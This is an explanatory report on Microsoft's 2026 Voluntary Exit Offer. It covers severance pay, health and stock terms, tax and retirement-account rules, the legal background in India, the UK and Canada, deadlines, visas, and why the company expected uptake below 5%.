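In July, Microsoft paid for six months of health insurance and offered up to 12 more months through COBRA. COBRA (the Consolidated Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act) is a federal law that lets people who leave a job stay on their former employer's health plan, usually for 18 months. The cover is the same but costs the former employee much more, because employers normally pay most of the premium for their staff and someone on COBRA may have to pay all of it, plus an administration fee of up to 2%.

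The six paid months appear to be part of the 18. Avier Advisors reports that in past layoffs Microsoft paid people's COBRA premiums for up to six months, which leaves them to pay for the other 12. On the July terms, someone who left on 31 December 2026 would have free cover until the end of June 2027 and could buy it until the end of June 2028. Kanchwala notes that the October offer left out the extended cover that had made the spring programme attractive.

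A person deciding in November could not know the full price of those 12 months, because Microsoft had not yet set the rates for the first half of 2028. Microsoft updates its COBRA rates every calendar year and typically releases the new ones in the first few weeks of November, so the 2027 rates should have come out before the deadline for accepting the offer. Many people will never need COBRA because they will get insurance through a new job.

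### Stock

Employees laid off in July had their stock continue vesting for six or twelve months, depending on their length of service. Tilo's summary doesn't give the cutoff. In the spring programme, it was 25 years of continuous service, or within a year of reaching 25, according to Avier Advisors. If October's terms used a similar cutoff, most people would get six months.

An employee who receives shares each August would get another batch under the twelve-month period but not under the six-month period. Employees who receive shares more often would lose less because of the choice of date.

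Some older employees may do much better because of a separate company rule, which Avier Advisors calls "55 and 15". It applies to people who are at least 55 with at least 15 years of continuous service, and to anyone who has reached 65. When they leave, eligible stock awards that Microsoft granted more than a year earlier continue to vest. The spring programme relaxed the rule for people within a year of qualifying. The rule seems to be a standing benefit, so an employee who already met it would presumably keep those awards after taking the October offer. For a 57-year-old with 20 years' service and several years of unvested shares, the awards could be worth more than the cash.

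### Help with finding work

Microsoft described this part of the package only in general terms, such as the "career transition services" in Stan's account. In July, Coleman was no more specific when promising laid-off employees "financial support and resources to help them take their next step".

The May 2025 guide, which covers an earlier layoff, directs people to a registration page at LHH, an outplacement company. Employers pay such companies to help former staff find jobs, typically through coaching, CV advice and practice interviews. The guide doesn't specify which of these Microsoft bought or for how long, and Microsoft may have changed its supplier or the service since then.

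Staff laid off in 2025 also had a dedicated email address for questions and a period to look for another job inside Microsoft, which may have been more valuable than coaching. According to Millward, Microsoft had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles in the year to July 2026, including 500 that month. Such a period would make little sense for people who had just agreed to leave, so an employee who mainly wanted a different job at Microsoft had good reason to look for one before accepting the offer.

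### Tax on the payment

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats severance as wages, so Microsoft must withhold income tax and Social Security and Medicare contributions before paying it. Employers can generally withhold federal income tax at a flat 22% on lump sums and other payments outside the normal payroll, up to $1 million a year. Microsoft's *Plan documents and tax information* assumes the same rate in a footnote about the tax on health-club membership.

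For the level 63 employee, the 22% withholding is about $10,700, and Social Security and Medicare taxes are about $3,700. That leaves around $34,100 of the original $48,500, before any state deductions. The 22% is an advance on the year's income tax, so an employee in a higher bracket will owe more when they file their return, and one with little other income that year may get money back.

The IRS taxes wages in the year a person receives them, and a lump sum paid within 30 days of the 31 December departure date would probably arrive in January 2027. Our level 66 employee would then have $230,000 of salary in 2026 and $172,500 of severance in 2027. If the severance arrived in 2026, all $402,500 would count as that year's income, and more of it would be taxed at higher rates. The January payment helps most if the employee plans to take much of 2027 off, and less if they start another well-paid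 job straight away.

Shares that vest after an employee leaves also count as wages, at their market value on the day they vest. An employee with a large batch vesting in the spring of 2027 would need to add its value to the severance when estimating that year's tax.

### The 401(k) rule for people aged 55 and over

A 401(k) is a retirement savings account that an employer sets up for its staff. People who withdraw money before age 59½ normally pay a 10% additional tax as well as income tax. Under an IRS exception, those who leave their employer in or after the calendar year in which they turn 55 can withdraw from that employer's plan without the extra 10%.

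The exception does not cover an individual retirement account (IRA), which a person holds separately from any employer. Many people move their 401(k) savings into an IRA when they change jobs, which can be expensive here. Liverance (2026), in *Satya Nadella's Microsoft Offered 60,000 Employees a Buyout*, gives a hypothetical example on the financial site 24/7 Wall St. A 57-year-old with $1 million in Microsoft's plan takes the offer and needs $5,000 a month for 18 months, or $90,000 in all. If she withdraws that money directly from the plan, she pays only income tax on it. If she first moves the whole account to an IRA, the same withdrawals cost her another $9,000.

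Liverance reports that Microsoft's plan allows partial and monthly withdrawals. The exception would be little use if people had to take out everything at once. The details are worth checking in the plan's legal documents, which Microsoft (2025) warns prevail over its summary for staff if the two conflict.

Moving everything to an IRA can also cost people money if their 401(k) contains Microsoft shares that have risen a lot in value. Tax law lets some departing employees take such shares out of the plan directly, pay ordinary income tax on what the shares originally cost, and pay the lower capital gains rate on the growth when they sell. Once the shares are in an IRA, every withdrawal counts as ordinary income. Avier Advisors warned spring retirees that it was easy to give up this option by accident.

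Because Microsoft fixed the leaving date, whether an employee could use the age exception depended on their year of birth. Anyone born in 1971 or earlier would turn 55 by 31 December 2026 and could use it, but a colleague born on 1 January 1972 would turn 55 the day after leaving and could not. Unless another exception applied, that colleague would face the 10% tax on withdrawals until the middle of 2031.

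## How did the terms differ in Canada, India and the United Kingdom?

Microsoft published no separate pay terms for Canada, India or the United Kingdom. It told reporters only that its standard severance varied with local markets and labour laws. Indian news outlets reported a formula for staff in India without naming their source. By early December, no such formula had appeared for Britain or Canada.

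| Country | Microsoft staff | Pay reported for the October offer |
|---|---|---|
| India | About 23,000 | One month's base salary for each completed year of service |
| United Kingdom | About 6,000 | None |
| Canada | More than 5,900 in 2025 | None |

The Canadian headcount is the roughest of the three because Samfiru Tumarkin LLP, an employment law firm, took it from LinkedIn. Microsoft had 121,000 employees in the United States at the end of June, according to *Microsoft offers voluntary redundancy to up to 60,000 staff* (Ingham, 2026), an article in the British magazine Business Matters. The four workforces total about 156,000, so roughly 38% of Microsoft's staff in these countries were eligible. This narrows the earlier range, which was between 27% and about half.

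Each country's law sets minimum payments for people whose employers dismiss them, but someone who agrees to leave may have no right to those payments. The worked examples below therefore illustrate the legal background to the offer, not what Microsoft paid.

### India

The reported package was one month's base salary for every completed year of service, plus health insurance and career transition services. These terms appeared on the day of the announcement in Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Announces Voluntary Exit Offer For 60,000 Eligible Employees Globally* (2026), a PTI news agency story, and in The New Indian Express' *Microsoft offers voluntary exit package to 60K employees* (2026). The two articles share whole sentences, so they are almost certainly one report. Both introduce the terms with "is understood", and readers can't tell whether the information came from Microsoft, an employee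 or the offer documents. Kanchwala wrote the next morning that no country-specific figures were public, although the same newspaper had published the one-month figure the night before.

If the formula is right, it was more generous relative to salary than the reported US rate for level 64 and below. An engineer with 12 years' service would get 12 months' base salary, compared with 24 weeks in the US. Neither Indian article mentions stock, a minimum payment or a cap. A minimum would matter to recent hires like Meera, the invented engineer who joined in Hyderabad in March 2026. She would leave on 31 December before completing a year, so the formula alone would pay her nothing.

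India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, requires employers to compensate workers they "retrench", which broadly means dismissing them for reasons other than misconduct. People who do skilled, technical or clerical work can count as workers whatever their salary. The code excludes people employed mainly as managers or administrators, and supervisors earning more than 18,000 rupees a month, as almost any supervisor at Microsoft would. Courts look at a person's main duties, not just their job title, so an engineer who mainly writes software may count as a worker while their manager does not.

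A retrenched worker with at least a year's service is due one month's notice, or pay in place of it, plus 15 days' average pay for each completed year. If the engineer with 12 years' service counts as a worker and earns 200,000 rupees a month, the compensation would be six months' pay, or 1.2 million rupees, half of what the reported Microsoft formula would give. But the code's definition of retrenchment excludes voluntary retirement, so an engineer who chose to leave would probably have no right to the 1.2 million.

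A volunteer does have a right to gratuity, a lump sum that Indian employers owe to staff who leave after five years' service, even those who resign. Managers qualify as well as workers. It is usually 15 days' wages for each year of service, with a month counted as 26 working days, up to 2 million rupees. The same engineer would get about 1.38 million rupees if the whole salary counted as wages. PTI's report doesn't mention gratuity, so it is unclear whether the reported month's pay per year was in addition to it.

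Indian tax law also exempts up to 500,000 rupees of a voluntary retirement payment, once in a person's life. The Income-tax Act 2025, which replaced the 1961 Act in April 2026, keeps this relief as a deduction from salary and leaves the conditions to the tax rules. Under the long-standing conditions, the employee must have ten years' service or be at least 40. The scheme must be open to all employees except directors and aim to reduce the overall workforce, and the employer must not fill the vacancies.

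Microsoft's offer fits those conditions badly. It had no age or service requirement and excluded whole teams, and the company said the offer did not mean it needed fewer people. Microsoft may have written a separate scheme for India that met the conditions. If it did not, and the current rules repeat the old ones, employees there could not safely count on the relief. The relief is worth about 156,000 rupees to someone paying tax at 30% plus the 4% cess, a levy on the tax itself.

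### United Kingdom

No UK-specific terms were public on 2 December, according to *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer* (Ingham, 2026), which gives the US terms. Microsoft's UK press office had told Sky News it had no details to add on how many British employees would receive the offer.

Ingham's October article called the offer "voluntary redundancy", a term Coleman's memo did not use. The difference matters in British law, where a redundancy arises, roughly, when an employer closes a workplace or needs fewer people to do a particular kind of work. Someone who volunteers can still get statutory redundancy pay if the employer dismisses them because of the redundancy. If the two sides agree to end the job instead, there is no dismissal and so no statutory payment.

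Microsoft's public comments suggest that the British exits were agreed departures, because saying it doesn't need fewer people comes close to denying that there was a redundancy. Microsoft could still have treated some departures as redundancies in its British paperwork, for instance in a team whose leader planned to leave the posts empty.

Statutory redundancy pay requires two years' service and depends on age. WageHour Tools' *UK Redundancy Pay Calculator* (2026) gives the rates as half a week's pay for each full year worked under age 22, one week's pay for each year from 22 to 40, and one and a half weeks' pay for each year from 41, for up to 20 years. The statutory limit on the weekly pay used in the calculation rose from £719 to £751 in 2026, according to Employment Cases Update's *Employment Rights (Increase of limits) Order 2026* (2026), and the law firm Littler gives the resulting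 maximum payment as £22,530.

A hypothetical employee in Reading is 45, has 12 full years' service and earns £1,500 a week. Four years count for one and a half weeks each and the other eight for one week each, making 14 weeks. At £751 a week, the legal minimum is £10,514, about half of what this person normally earns in 14 weeks. For well-paid staff, the statutory figure is a poor guide to what a large employer might offer. There is no evidence that Microsoft used its lower US rate in Britain, but at that rate the same employee would have received 24 weeks' full pay, or £36,000.

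The first £30,000 of compensation for losing a job is normally free of income tax in the UK, whether or not the job was redundant. If the whole £36,000 qualified, an employee taxed at the 40% rate would pay £2,400, because only the last £6,000 would be taxable. The bill could be much higher if part of the money replaced notice the employee didn't work. Someone with 12 years' service is entitled to at least 12 weeks' notice, and HM Revenue and Customs treats payment for any unworked weeks as ordinary taxable earnings. Unpaid wages and holiday pay don't qualify for the exemption either.

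Microsoft probably asked British volunteers to sign a settlement agreement, in which an employee gives up specified legal claims in return for money. For claims over most employment rights, including unfair dismissal, the agreement must be in writing, and the employee must first get advice on it from an independent adviser, such as a solicitor or an authorised union official. Without that advice, the employee might still be able to bring those claims after signing. Employers often pay some or all of the adviser's fee.

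The right to claim for unfair dismissal may soon be worth more. The main award is currently capped at £123,543 or 52 weeks' pay, whichever is lower, according to the law firm CMS's guide *Employment rates and limits* (2026). Littler expects changes under the Employment Rights Act 2025 to remove the cap in January 2027, just after Microsoft's volunteers leave. Anyone who turned down the offer and was unfairly dismissed after that could have a larger claim. A properly handled redundancy is usually a fair dismissal, so the change would not raise Microsoft's costs for every later layoff.

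### Canada

Microsoft had not disclosed a single severance formula for Canadian staff, according to Samfiru Tumarkin LLP's *Microsoft Layoffs 2026* (2026). The firm's 1 December update (Samfiru Tumarkin LLP, 2026) still gave no figures for the offer. The firm was advertising for Microsoft employees as clients, so its hints that a lawyer could get them more money warrant some caution. But it also had good reason to publish the terms if it could, so the lack of figures is fairly good evidence that the terms weren't public.

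The provinces set minimum payments for most private employers, and the amounts differ a lot. An Ontario employer that dismisses someone without cause must give up to eight weeks' notice or termination pay instead. Large employers there also owe severance pay to people with at least five years' service, at one week's pay per year up to 26 weeks. The two payments are separate, as Achkar Law's *Microsoft Canada Layoffs and Severance Pay* explains. Alberta and British Columbia also require up to eight weeks' notice or pay in place of it, but no additional severance pay.

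If Microsoft dismissed an employee in Toronto who had 12 years' service and earned C$2,500 a week, it would owe at least eight weeks' termination pay and 12 weeks' severance pay, or C$50,000 in total. In Vancouver, it would owe the same employee at least eight weeks' pay, or C$20,000.

Canadian courts often award much more than the minimum. Unless an employment contract validly limits what a dismissed person can receive, judges expect the employer to give "reasonable notice" or pay for it. They set the length based on the employee's age, years of service, type of job and chances of finding similar work. Samfiru Tumarkin, a law firm, puts the maximum at 24 months' pay for non-union staff in Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia. Awards near that level usually go to older people with long service, and the firm has an incentive to emphasize the maximum because it is seeking clients.

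Lawyers sometimes use a month's pay for each year of service as a rough starting point, though courts have refused to make it a rule. On that basis our employee might hope for about a year's pay, or C$130,000. Lost bonuses and stock can add to a claim.

A volunteer normally gives up the chance to make such a claim by accepting the offer's terms and signing a release, a promise not to seek more. Declining a voluntary offer is not in itself grounds for dismissal, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary. A long-serving Canadian employee who expected a layoff soon could therefore have had a good financial reason to wait for it, especially if Microsoft's offer was close to the provincial minimum. People who lose their jobs in these three provinces typically have two years to sue for wrongful dismissal, according to Samfiru Tumarkin, so they don't need to accept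 the first severance package they are offered.

Under Canadian tax law, most severance is a "retiring allowance", even if the recipient isn't retiring. The whole amount is taxable, with no equivalent of Britain's £30,000 exemption. Outside Quebec, employers withhold 30% of lump sums above C$15,000, so an employee with a retiring allowance of C$50,000 would initially receive C$35,000. The employee then pays more tax or gets a refund after filing a tax return. Pay that an employer owes in place of notice is ordinary employment income, and the employer deducts pension and employment insurance contributions from it as well as tax.

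People can postpone tax on a retiring allowance by moving it into a registered retirement savings plan (RRSP), if they have unused contribution room. Those who worked for the employer before 1996 can transfer an extra C$2,000 for each of those years, including part years. Someone who joined Microsoft in 1993 could transfer an extra C$6,000, but most people eligible in October would have joined too late to qualify for the extra amount.

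## How did an employee accept, and by when?

Employees in the United States had to sign a separation agreement by 9 December 2026 to accept the offer, according to Avier Advisors. They then had seven days to change their minds, and those who did not would leave on 31 December. The reported deadline in India was 1 December. No date specific to Britain or Canada was public by early December, and Coleman's memo gave no closing date.

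### The timetable

According to Kanchwala, Microsoft told staff on Monday 26 October that eligible employees would receive an email within hours with a link to the details of their own offer. Seattle television station KIRO 7 also reported in *Microsoft offers ‘voluntary exit offer’ for thousands of employees* (2026) that the emails were going out that Monday.

The Free Press Journal reported a 1 December deadline for India in the same agency story that gave the Indian pay formula. Like the formula, the date has no named source, and the story introduces it with "it is learnt". The date is plausible, because Herrera reported that staff in all four countries had to accept by the first week of December.

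The US date is more precise. Ingham cites a timeline from Avier Advisors that puts the signing deadline at 11.59pm Pacific time on Wednesday 9 December. What We Will's *Microsoft Workers Solidarity Call* (2026), a web page from a group campaigning for workers' interests in AI, gives the same day. The group planned an online call for 7 December with a discussion for "fence-sitters", so it evidently expected some people to still be undecided then. Neither organisation speaks for Microsoft, and one could have copied the date from the other. But Avier advises Microsoft employees, and the campaigners had arranged for Microsoft workers to explain the offer, so both probably knew people who had the documents.

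The 9 December deadline in Ingham's headline is less certain for Britain than it appears, because the article takes the date from Avier's timeline, which doesn't say whether it applies outside the United States. If Microsoft used one worldwide cutoff, it would fall at 7.59am on 10 December in London and 2.59am in Toronto. For Canada, Herrera's "first week of December" is the best public guide.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Evidence |
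|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Email with a link to the employee's own terms | Kanchwala and KIRO 7 |
| 1 December | Deadline to decide in India | Free Press Journal, without a named source |
| 9 December | Deadline to sign in the US | Avier's timeline, cited by Ingham |
| 16 December | End of the seven days for someone in the US who signed on 9 December | Calculated |
| 31 December | Departure in all four countries | Herrera |

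Strictly, 9 December is in the second week of the month, but it is also in the first full working week, which may be what Microsoft meant. Or there may have been one date for deciding and a later one for signing, as there was in the spring.

### The release of claims and the 45-day rule

American age-discrimination law probably explains why the US deadline fell when it did.

The October agreement almost certainly requires employees to give up legal claims against Microsoft. Companies that pay people to leave usually want this in return, and Microsoft required it in the spring, in a document that Avier Advisors calls the "Voluntary Retirement Separation Agreement and Release". The October offer also gives employees seven days to change their minds. US law requires that period when an older worker gives up age-discrimination claims, and an employer has little other reason to offer exactly seven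 days.

The rules come from the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990. Someone aged 40 or over can give up an age-discrimination claim only if the employer meets certain conditions. For example, the agreement must specifically refer to those rights, and the employer must offer something the worker was not already owed and advise them in writing to consult a lawyer. The worker must also have at least 21 days to consider an individual offer, or 45 days for a group offer. The Voluntary Exit Offer is a group offer, since 60,000 people are eligible. The seven-day period for revoking the agreement starts when the worker signs, and the two sides can't agree to shorten it.

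Counted from 26 October, the 45 days end on Thursday 10 December. A signing deadline of Friday 4 December would have given people only 39 days, and 1 December only 36, so Microsoft could not safely have imposed either on older American staff. India has no equivalent rule, which may be why the deadline there was earlier.

The reported US deadline of 9 December is the 45th day if 26 October counts as the first. Lawyers normally start counting on the following day, which would make 10 December the 45th day. Microsoft's lawyers presumably noticed this, and the agreement may include a detail missing from Avier's timeline.

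In the spring, Microsoft set separate deadlines for deciding and signing. Employees had to elect to take part by 8 June, which Avier described as giving them roughly 30 days. They had until 22 June to sign the release, about 45 days after the documents arrived, and until 29 June to rescind it. Separate deadlines in October would explain how employees could have to decide in the first week of December and sign by the 9th. However, What We Will calls 9 December the "decision deadline", which suggests there was only one deadline.

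An employee could sign before the 45 days were up, as long as the employer didn't pressure them by threatening to withdraw the offer sooner or by giving better terms to people who signed quickly.

An employer that breaks these rules can pay for a release and still face a lawsuit. Entergy Operations, a nuclear plant operator, gave Dolores Oubre 14 days to consider her severance agreement and no time to revoke it. She signed, collected about $6,000 and sued for age discrimination. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that the release did not block her claim and that she could sue without returning the money.

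The 45 days protect only the age-discrimination claims of people aged 40 and over. Microsoft could have set an earlier deadline for a 30-year-old, though one date for everybody is easier to administer. An age-claim release can't cover events after the worker signs it, so someone who signed on 9 December would keep the right to sue over any age discrimination during their last three weeks at work. Some employers therefore ask people to sign a second release on their final day, but it is not publicly known whether Microsoft did.

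### Refusals, delays and changes of mind

It is unclear whether Microsoft could refuse an eligible employee who accepted. The accounts by Herrera, Ingham and Kanchwala don't mention an approval step.

Some employers approve or deny applications before sending separation agreements. Under the University of Colorado Boulder's *Voluntary Retirement Incentive Program Timeline* (2024), staff applied first, and human resources sent approvals and denials on 18 October and separation agreements on 22 October. Applicants then had 45 days to consider the agreement and seven days to revoke it, as in Microsoft's reported timetable.

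Microsoft seems to have made its choices beforehand, when leaders picked the participating teams. If the agreement needed only the employee's signature, signing it would normally complete the deal. But the documents could still have let Microsoft turn someone down or delay their departure, perhaps to keep an engineer until a product shipped. In the spring, the departure date was fixed, and Avier told retirees they could not extend it. Herrera gives a single date for October too, which suggests Microsoft did not plan to negotiate dates individually.

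The single date could also be awkward for employees. Someone with a new job starting in mid-November would have had to ask the new employer to wait, or ask Microsoft whether they could leave early and keep the package, since an ordinary resignation in November would probably have forfeited it.

In the US, an employee could withdraw an acceptance within seven days of signing. Someone who signed on 20 November had until 27 November, even though the offer was open until 9 December. After the seven days, the agreement was binding and the employee could stay only with Microsoft's consent. In the other three countries, any right to withdraw depended on Microsoft's documents and local law. British law, for instance, gives no cooling-off period after an employee signs a settlement agreement.

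### Work visas

Under the long-standing rule, an H-1B worker who took the offer could normally stay in the United States for up to 60 days after their job ended on 31 December, or until their authorised stay ran out if that came first. That gives the worker until 1 March 2027 at the latest to have a new employer file a petition for them, apply for a different immigration status or leave the country. A spouse or child whose visa depends on the worker's faces the same deadline.

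Severance doesn't extend this period, even if it equals 39 weeks' pay. An employee who started looking for a new sponsor on 26 October would have 126 days until 1 March, while one who started on 9 December would have 82. People laid off in July probably had about 120 days, because Microsoft kept them on the payroll for 60 days and the immigration service usually counts the period from the last day of paid employment. So visa holders considering the October offer had good reason to start looking well before they signed.

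An employer that dismisses an H-1B worker before the authorised period ends must also offer to pay the reasonable cost of the journey home. It has no such duty to a worker who resigns, and accepting a buyout may count as resigning.

Leaving could also set back a green card application. A worker with an approved petition can usually keep their place in the queue, but a new employer normally has to start its own sponsorship.

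Sponsored workers in Britain also face a short deadline, because the Home Office normally cuts their permission to stay to 60 days once their employer reports that they have left. In Canada, someone whose work permit names Microsoft can usually stay until it expires but needs new authorisation to work elsewhere. It is unknown whether Microsoft offered visa holders legal help or a later leaving date.

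### Unemployment benefit

US employees who accepted the offer could not count on unemployment benefits. Rules vary by state, but people who quit without what the state considers good cause generally don't qualify, and accepting a buyout can count as quitting.

Washington, where Microsoft has its headquarters, treats some employees who volunteer to leave as laid off for the purpose of unemployment benefits. The employer must have announced in writing that it planned to reduce its workforce through layoffs and that employees could volunteer to be included, and it must have made the final decision about who would go. Microsoft's offer fits these conditions poorly, because the company said it did not need fewer people and the employee apparently had the final say. The state pays high earners more than $1,100 a week for up to 26 weeks, so a successful claim could be worth over $28,000.

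Canada has a similar exception. People who leave voluntarily usually can't claim Employment Insurance, but they may qualify if they left as part of a workforce reduction and their departure saved a colleague's job. An employee whose team planned to fill the vacancy would struggle to show that leaving had saved anyone's job.

Whether Microsoft would oppose claims for unemployment benefits is unknown. Signing a release would not stop anyone in the US from applying, because a private agreement can't waive the right to those benefits.

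### Returning to Microsoft or joining a competitor

For two years, Microsoft would not rehire anyone who accepted the offer, according to the Avier timeline that Ingham cites. Someone who left on 31 December 2026 could not be rehired until the end of 2028. Such a rule stops employees from collecting severance and returning soon afterwards.

It is unclear whether the ban covered agency work at Microsoft, jobs at LinkedIn and GitHub, or people who left in the other three countries. It is also unclear whether it applied to all of the game studios Microsoft owns.

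Most US staff probably faced few restrictions on joining a rival. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop enforcing noncompete clauses in the United States, which stop departing employees from working for a competitor, usually for a set period. It made an exception for its most senior leaders, a group that might include a general manager at level 69 but would not include an engineer at level 62. The exit agreement could still have included other restrictions, and staff normally remain bound by confidentiality after they leave.

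Clauses that stop people from working for a competitor after they leave are generally void in India, but British courts will enforce one if it is reasonable and protects a legitimate business interest.

### Employees who declined

Employees who didn't want the offer apparently only had to leave the agreement unsigned. They kept their jobs, salaries and unvested stock. Microsoft promised them nothing more, and Kanchwala reports that the company had not ruled out layoffs.

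An employee who declined and was laid off in 2027 would presumably receive standard severance, the package on which Microsoft based the offer. They would also have earned several more months' salary, so even someone who expected a layoff could be better off declining. However, Microsoft could make its standard package less generous before then.

The October terms may also have been better than July's. Ingham, again citing Avier, gives two weeks' pay for every six months of service and 12 months of continued stock vesting in the US, without mentioning different rates for different levels. If those figures applied to everyone, they doubled July's pay rate for employees at level 64 and below and gave many employees six more months of vesting. A level 63 employee with seven years' service would get 28 weeks' pay instead of 14, which would make waiting for a layoff less attractive. But Avier's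 figures may describe only levels 65 to 67, whose rate was already two weeks.

*What We Will* describes employees choosing between leaving on their own terms and staying without knowing whether they would later be laid off. The July layoffs came four days after the spring programme's volunteers officially left.

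## Why did Microsoft expect few people to accept?

Microsoft expected fewer than 5% of the 60,000 eligible employees, or under 3,000 people, to take the Voluntary Exit Offer. The package was worth about as much as ordinary layoff severance, so it mainly suited people who already wanted to leave. No figure for actual uptake had appeared by 4 December, when *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees* (Devadasan, 2026) reported only the forecast. The US count can't be final before 16 December, because anyone who signs on the reported deadline of 9 December has seven days to back out.

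### The forecast

On the day of the announcement, Microsoft cited only the 3% to 5% uptake at other large technology companies. Four days later, John quoted a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the industry rate "feels accurate to us; we anticipate an under 5% uptake". Of 60,000 people, 3% to 5% is 1,800 to 3,000.

Neither John nor Herrera names the companies behind the 3% to 5% figure, so readers can't check whether those companies' offers resembled Microsoft's. Google is an obvious candidate because it offered buyouts to selected staff in 2025 and 2026.

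Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told staff in a memo on 28 October that "very few people" would accept "because of the growth opportunities here at Microsoft", according to Business Insider, which John cites. OPB reports that Microsoft also expected few to accept because the spring retirement programme had more generous terms than this offer, to encourage people to take it.

The second explanation is more convincing. Microsoft presumably offered much the same career opportunities in the spring, when more than 30% of eligible employees left. The company had also just seen how many people that package could attract, and it chose to offer a less generous one.

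### The spring Voluntary Retirement Program

Coleman announced the Voluntary Retirement Program on 23 April 2026. It was Microsoft's first voluntary retirement offer to US employees in the company's 51-year history, according to Quartz. Besides the limits on level and on age plus service, Microsoft excluded staff on sales incentive plans. That left about 8,750 people eligible.

Microsoft has said only that "more than 30%" of eligible employees accepted, which means at least 2,625 people. Millward puts the number at around 3,000, or 34%.

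The spring programme's main attraction was probably health insurance. *Microsoft's Voluntary Retirement Offer* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that retirees could keep their medical, dental and vision cover for up to five years. Microsoft paid for the first year, and retirees paid a standard fee after that. The cover ended at 65, when most Americans become eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

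An American who retires at 60 needs other health insurance for the five years before Medicare starts at 65. The spring offer covered all five years, but the October offer apparently did not. If it followed the July layoff terms, a 60-year-old who left on 31 December could stay on Microsoft's plan for 18 months and would then need other insurance for about three and a half years.

The table compares both voluntary programmes with the July layoffs. It shows the US terms for pay, vesting and health cover, and the layoff terms are those for people up to level 67.

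| | Voluntary Retirement Program, spring | Voluntary Exit Offer, October | Layoffs, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualified | US staff at level 67 or below with age plus service of at least 70, except those on sales incentive plans | Staff at level 70 or below in participating teams in four countries | People whose jobs Microsoft cut |
| Pay | 8 to 39 weeks | At least 8 weeks, more with longer service | 60 days to 39 weeks |
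| Extra stock vesting | 6 months for most, up to 12 for the longest-serving | Included; 12 months, according to Avier Advisors | 6 or 12 months |
| Health cover | Up to 5 years, the first paid by Microsoft | Included, but without the five-year extension | 6 months paid by Microsoft, then up to 12 at the employee's expense |
| Time to decide | About 30 days | About six weeks | None |

(Ofonagoro lists senior directors among those excluded in the spring. Quartz and the Daily Pioneer both put the limit at senior director, so they probably qualified.)

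### Who gains from a standard package

An engineer due 14 weeks' pay under the standard severance formula would benefit from the offer if she already planned to start a new job in January, because she would be paid for a move she would have made anyway. But if she likes her job and feels secure in it, 14 weeks' pay is too little to make up for giving it up.

Now suppose she wants to stay but thinks she has an even chance of being laid off in June. If she declines and Microsoft lays her off, she gets more than five months of salary and then roughly the same 14 weeks' pay. If Microsoft doesn't lay her off, she keeps her job. She is better off declining in both cases, whether she puts the risk at 10% or 90%.

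The calculation changes if she has something better to do with those months, if she expects Microsoft to reduce its severance before June, or if the voluntary package includes something that a layoff doesn't. The spring programme included five years of health cover, which a 60-year-old who waited to be laid off would have missed.

Employment lawyer Domenique Camacho Moran says in *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026) that buyouts usually attract people including employees who want a change, those who expect to find another good job, and underperformers who fear being fired. Underperformers may gain more from a buyout than our engineer would, because employers often pay no severance to people they dismiss for poor performance.

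One former employee seems to have missed the offer by a few months. *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a comment from Hacker News, a technology forum, in which this person describes resigning from a level 63 job in June after eight years at Microsoft in two stints, the last 18 months of them "deeply unproductive". If Microsoft had counted both stints and the person's team had taken part, waiting until October would have brought about 16 weeks' pay. The comment is anonymous and nobody can verify it, but a standard package works well for this sort of employee.

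Technology commentator Dare Obasanjo, whom Tsai also quotes, argues that the best people are the most likely to leave because they have other options even in a tough job market. But Microsoft's best-paid engineers often have the most unvested stock to lose, and severance based on salary alone would replace little of it.

Google tried to discourage its strongest staff from accepting a similar offer in 2025. Nick Fox, a senior vice president, wrote to employees who were performing well and excited about their work: "I really (really!) hope you don't take this!" Microsoft's spokesperson used milder language and told John that the company wanted "engaged talent".

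Some of the people who accept would have resigned soon without the payment. For example, a team of 1,000 might have 60 resignations in an ordinary year. If 40 people accept the offer, perhaps 25 of them would have left within the next 12 months anyway. The team would shrink by 40 on 31 December, but a year later it would be only about 15 people smaller than it would have been without the offer, even if its leader never filled the vacancies.

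### Could 18,000 people leave?

Millward calculated that 18,000 people, about 8% of Microsoft's workforce, would leave if uptake matched the spring rate. The arithmetic is correct and Millward states the assumption clearly, but the assumption is weak.

The spring rule covered people relatively close to retirement, while the October offer was open to people in their first job. Liverance makes the same objection to the 18,000 figure and adds that the October offer lacked the extended health cover.

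Many of the people most likely to volunteer had also recently turned down a better offer. About 6,100 of the 8,750 people eligible in the spring stayed at Microsoft. If all of them were eligible again in October and 30% accepted the worse terms, that would be about 1,800 people. If 3% to 5% of the other 53,900 also accepted, the total would be about 3,500 to 4,500. Even this generous estimate is no more than a quarter of 18,000.

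Obasanjo used the same calculation to claim that "Microsoft needs 18,000 people to leave the company" and would otherwise lay people off. But the 18,000 figure is a guess about how many people might accept, and CNBC's source said there was no company-wide target. The figure is therefore not evidence that more layoffs are coming, though Obasanjo may still be right that they are.

Uptake could still exceed 5%. If Avier Advisors is right about the US terms, many people at level 64 and below could get twice the pay they would have received in July. The formula reported for India, a month's salary for each year of service, is also generous. Employees may also be more nervous than staff at the companies Microsoft used for comparison, because Microsoft cut thousands of jobs in July and, according to Obasanjo, hundreds more in September. If 10% accepted, 6,000 people would leave, which is double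 Microsoft's upper estimate but a third of 18,000.

### What the offer might cost

Hood said Microsoft expected the spring programme to cost $900 million, according to Ofonagoro. This was a forecast, though later reports often give it as the actual cost. Millward reports that Microsoft cited "lower-than-expected expenses" for the programme in its July results. Either fewer people left than the company had planned for, or each departure cost less.

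Dividing $900 million by 2,625 people gives about $343,000 each. The true average was probably lower, since the programme cost less than forecast and more than 2,625 people may have left.

No comparable forecast for the October offer has emerged. Hood spoke to analysts on 28 October, two days after Coleman's announcement. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) and *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, both cover that call but give no cost for the offer. The financial results and business highlights in *FY27 Q1*, Microsoft's earnings release from the same day, don't give one either.

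The total cost may have been too small to attract attention. If 3,000 people left at $343,000 each, the offer would cost about $1 billion, roughly 2% of Microsoft's $45.9 billion operating income (profit before interest and tax) in the quarter to September. The actual cost per person should be well below $343,000, because most of these employees have shorter service, none gets five years of health cover, and some earn Indian salaries.

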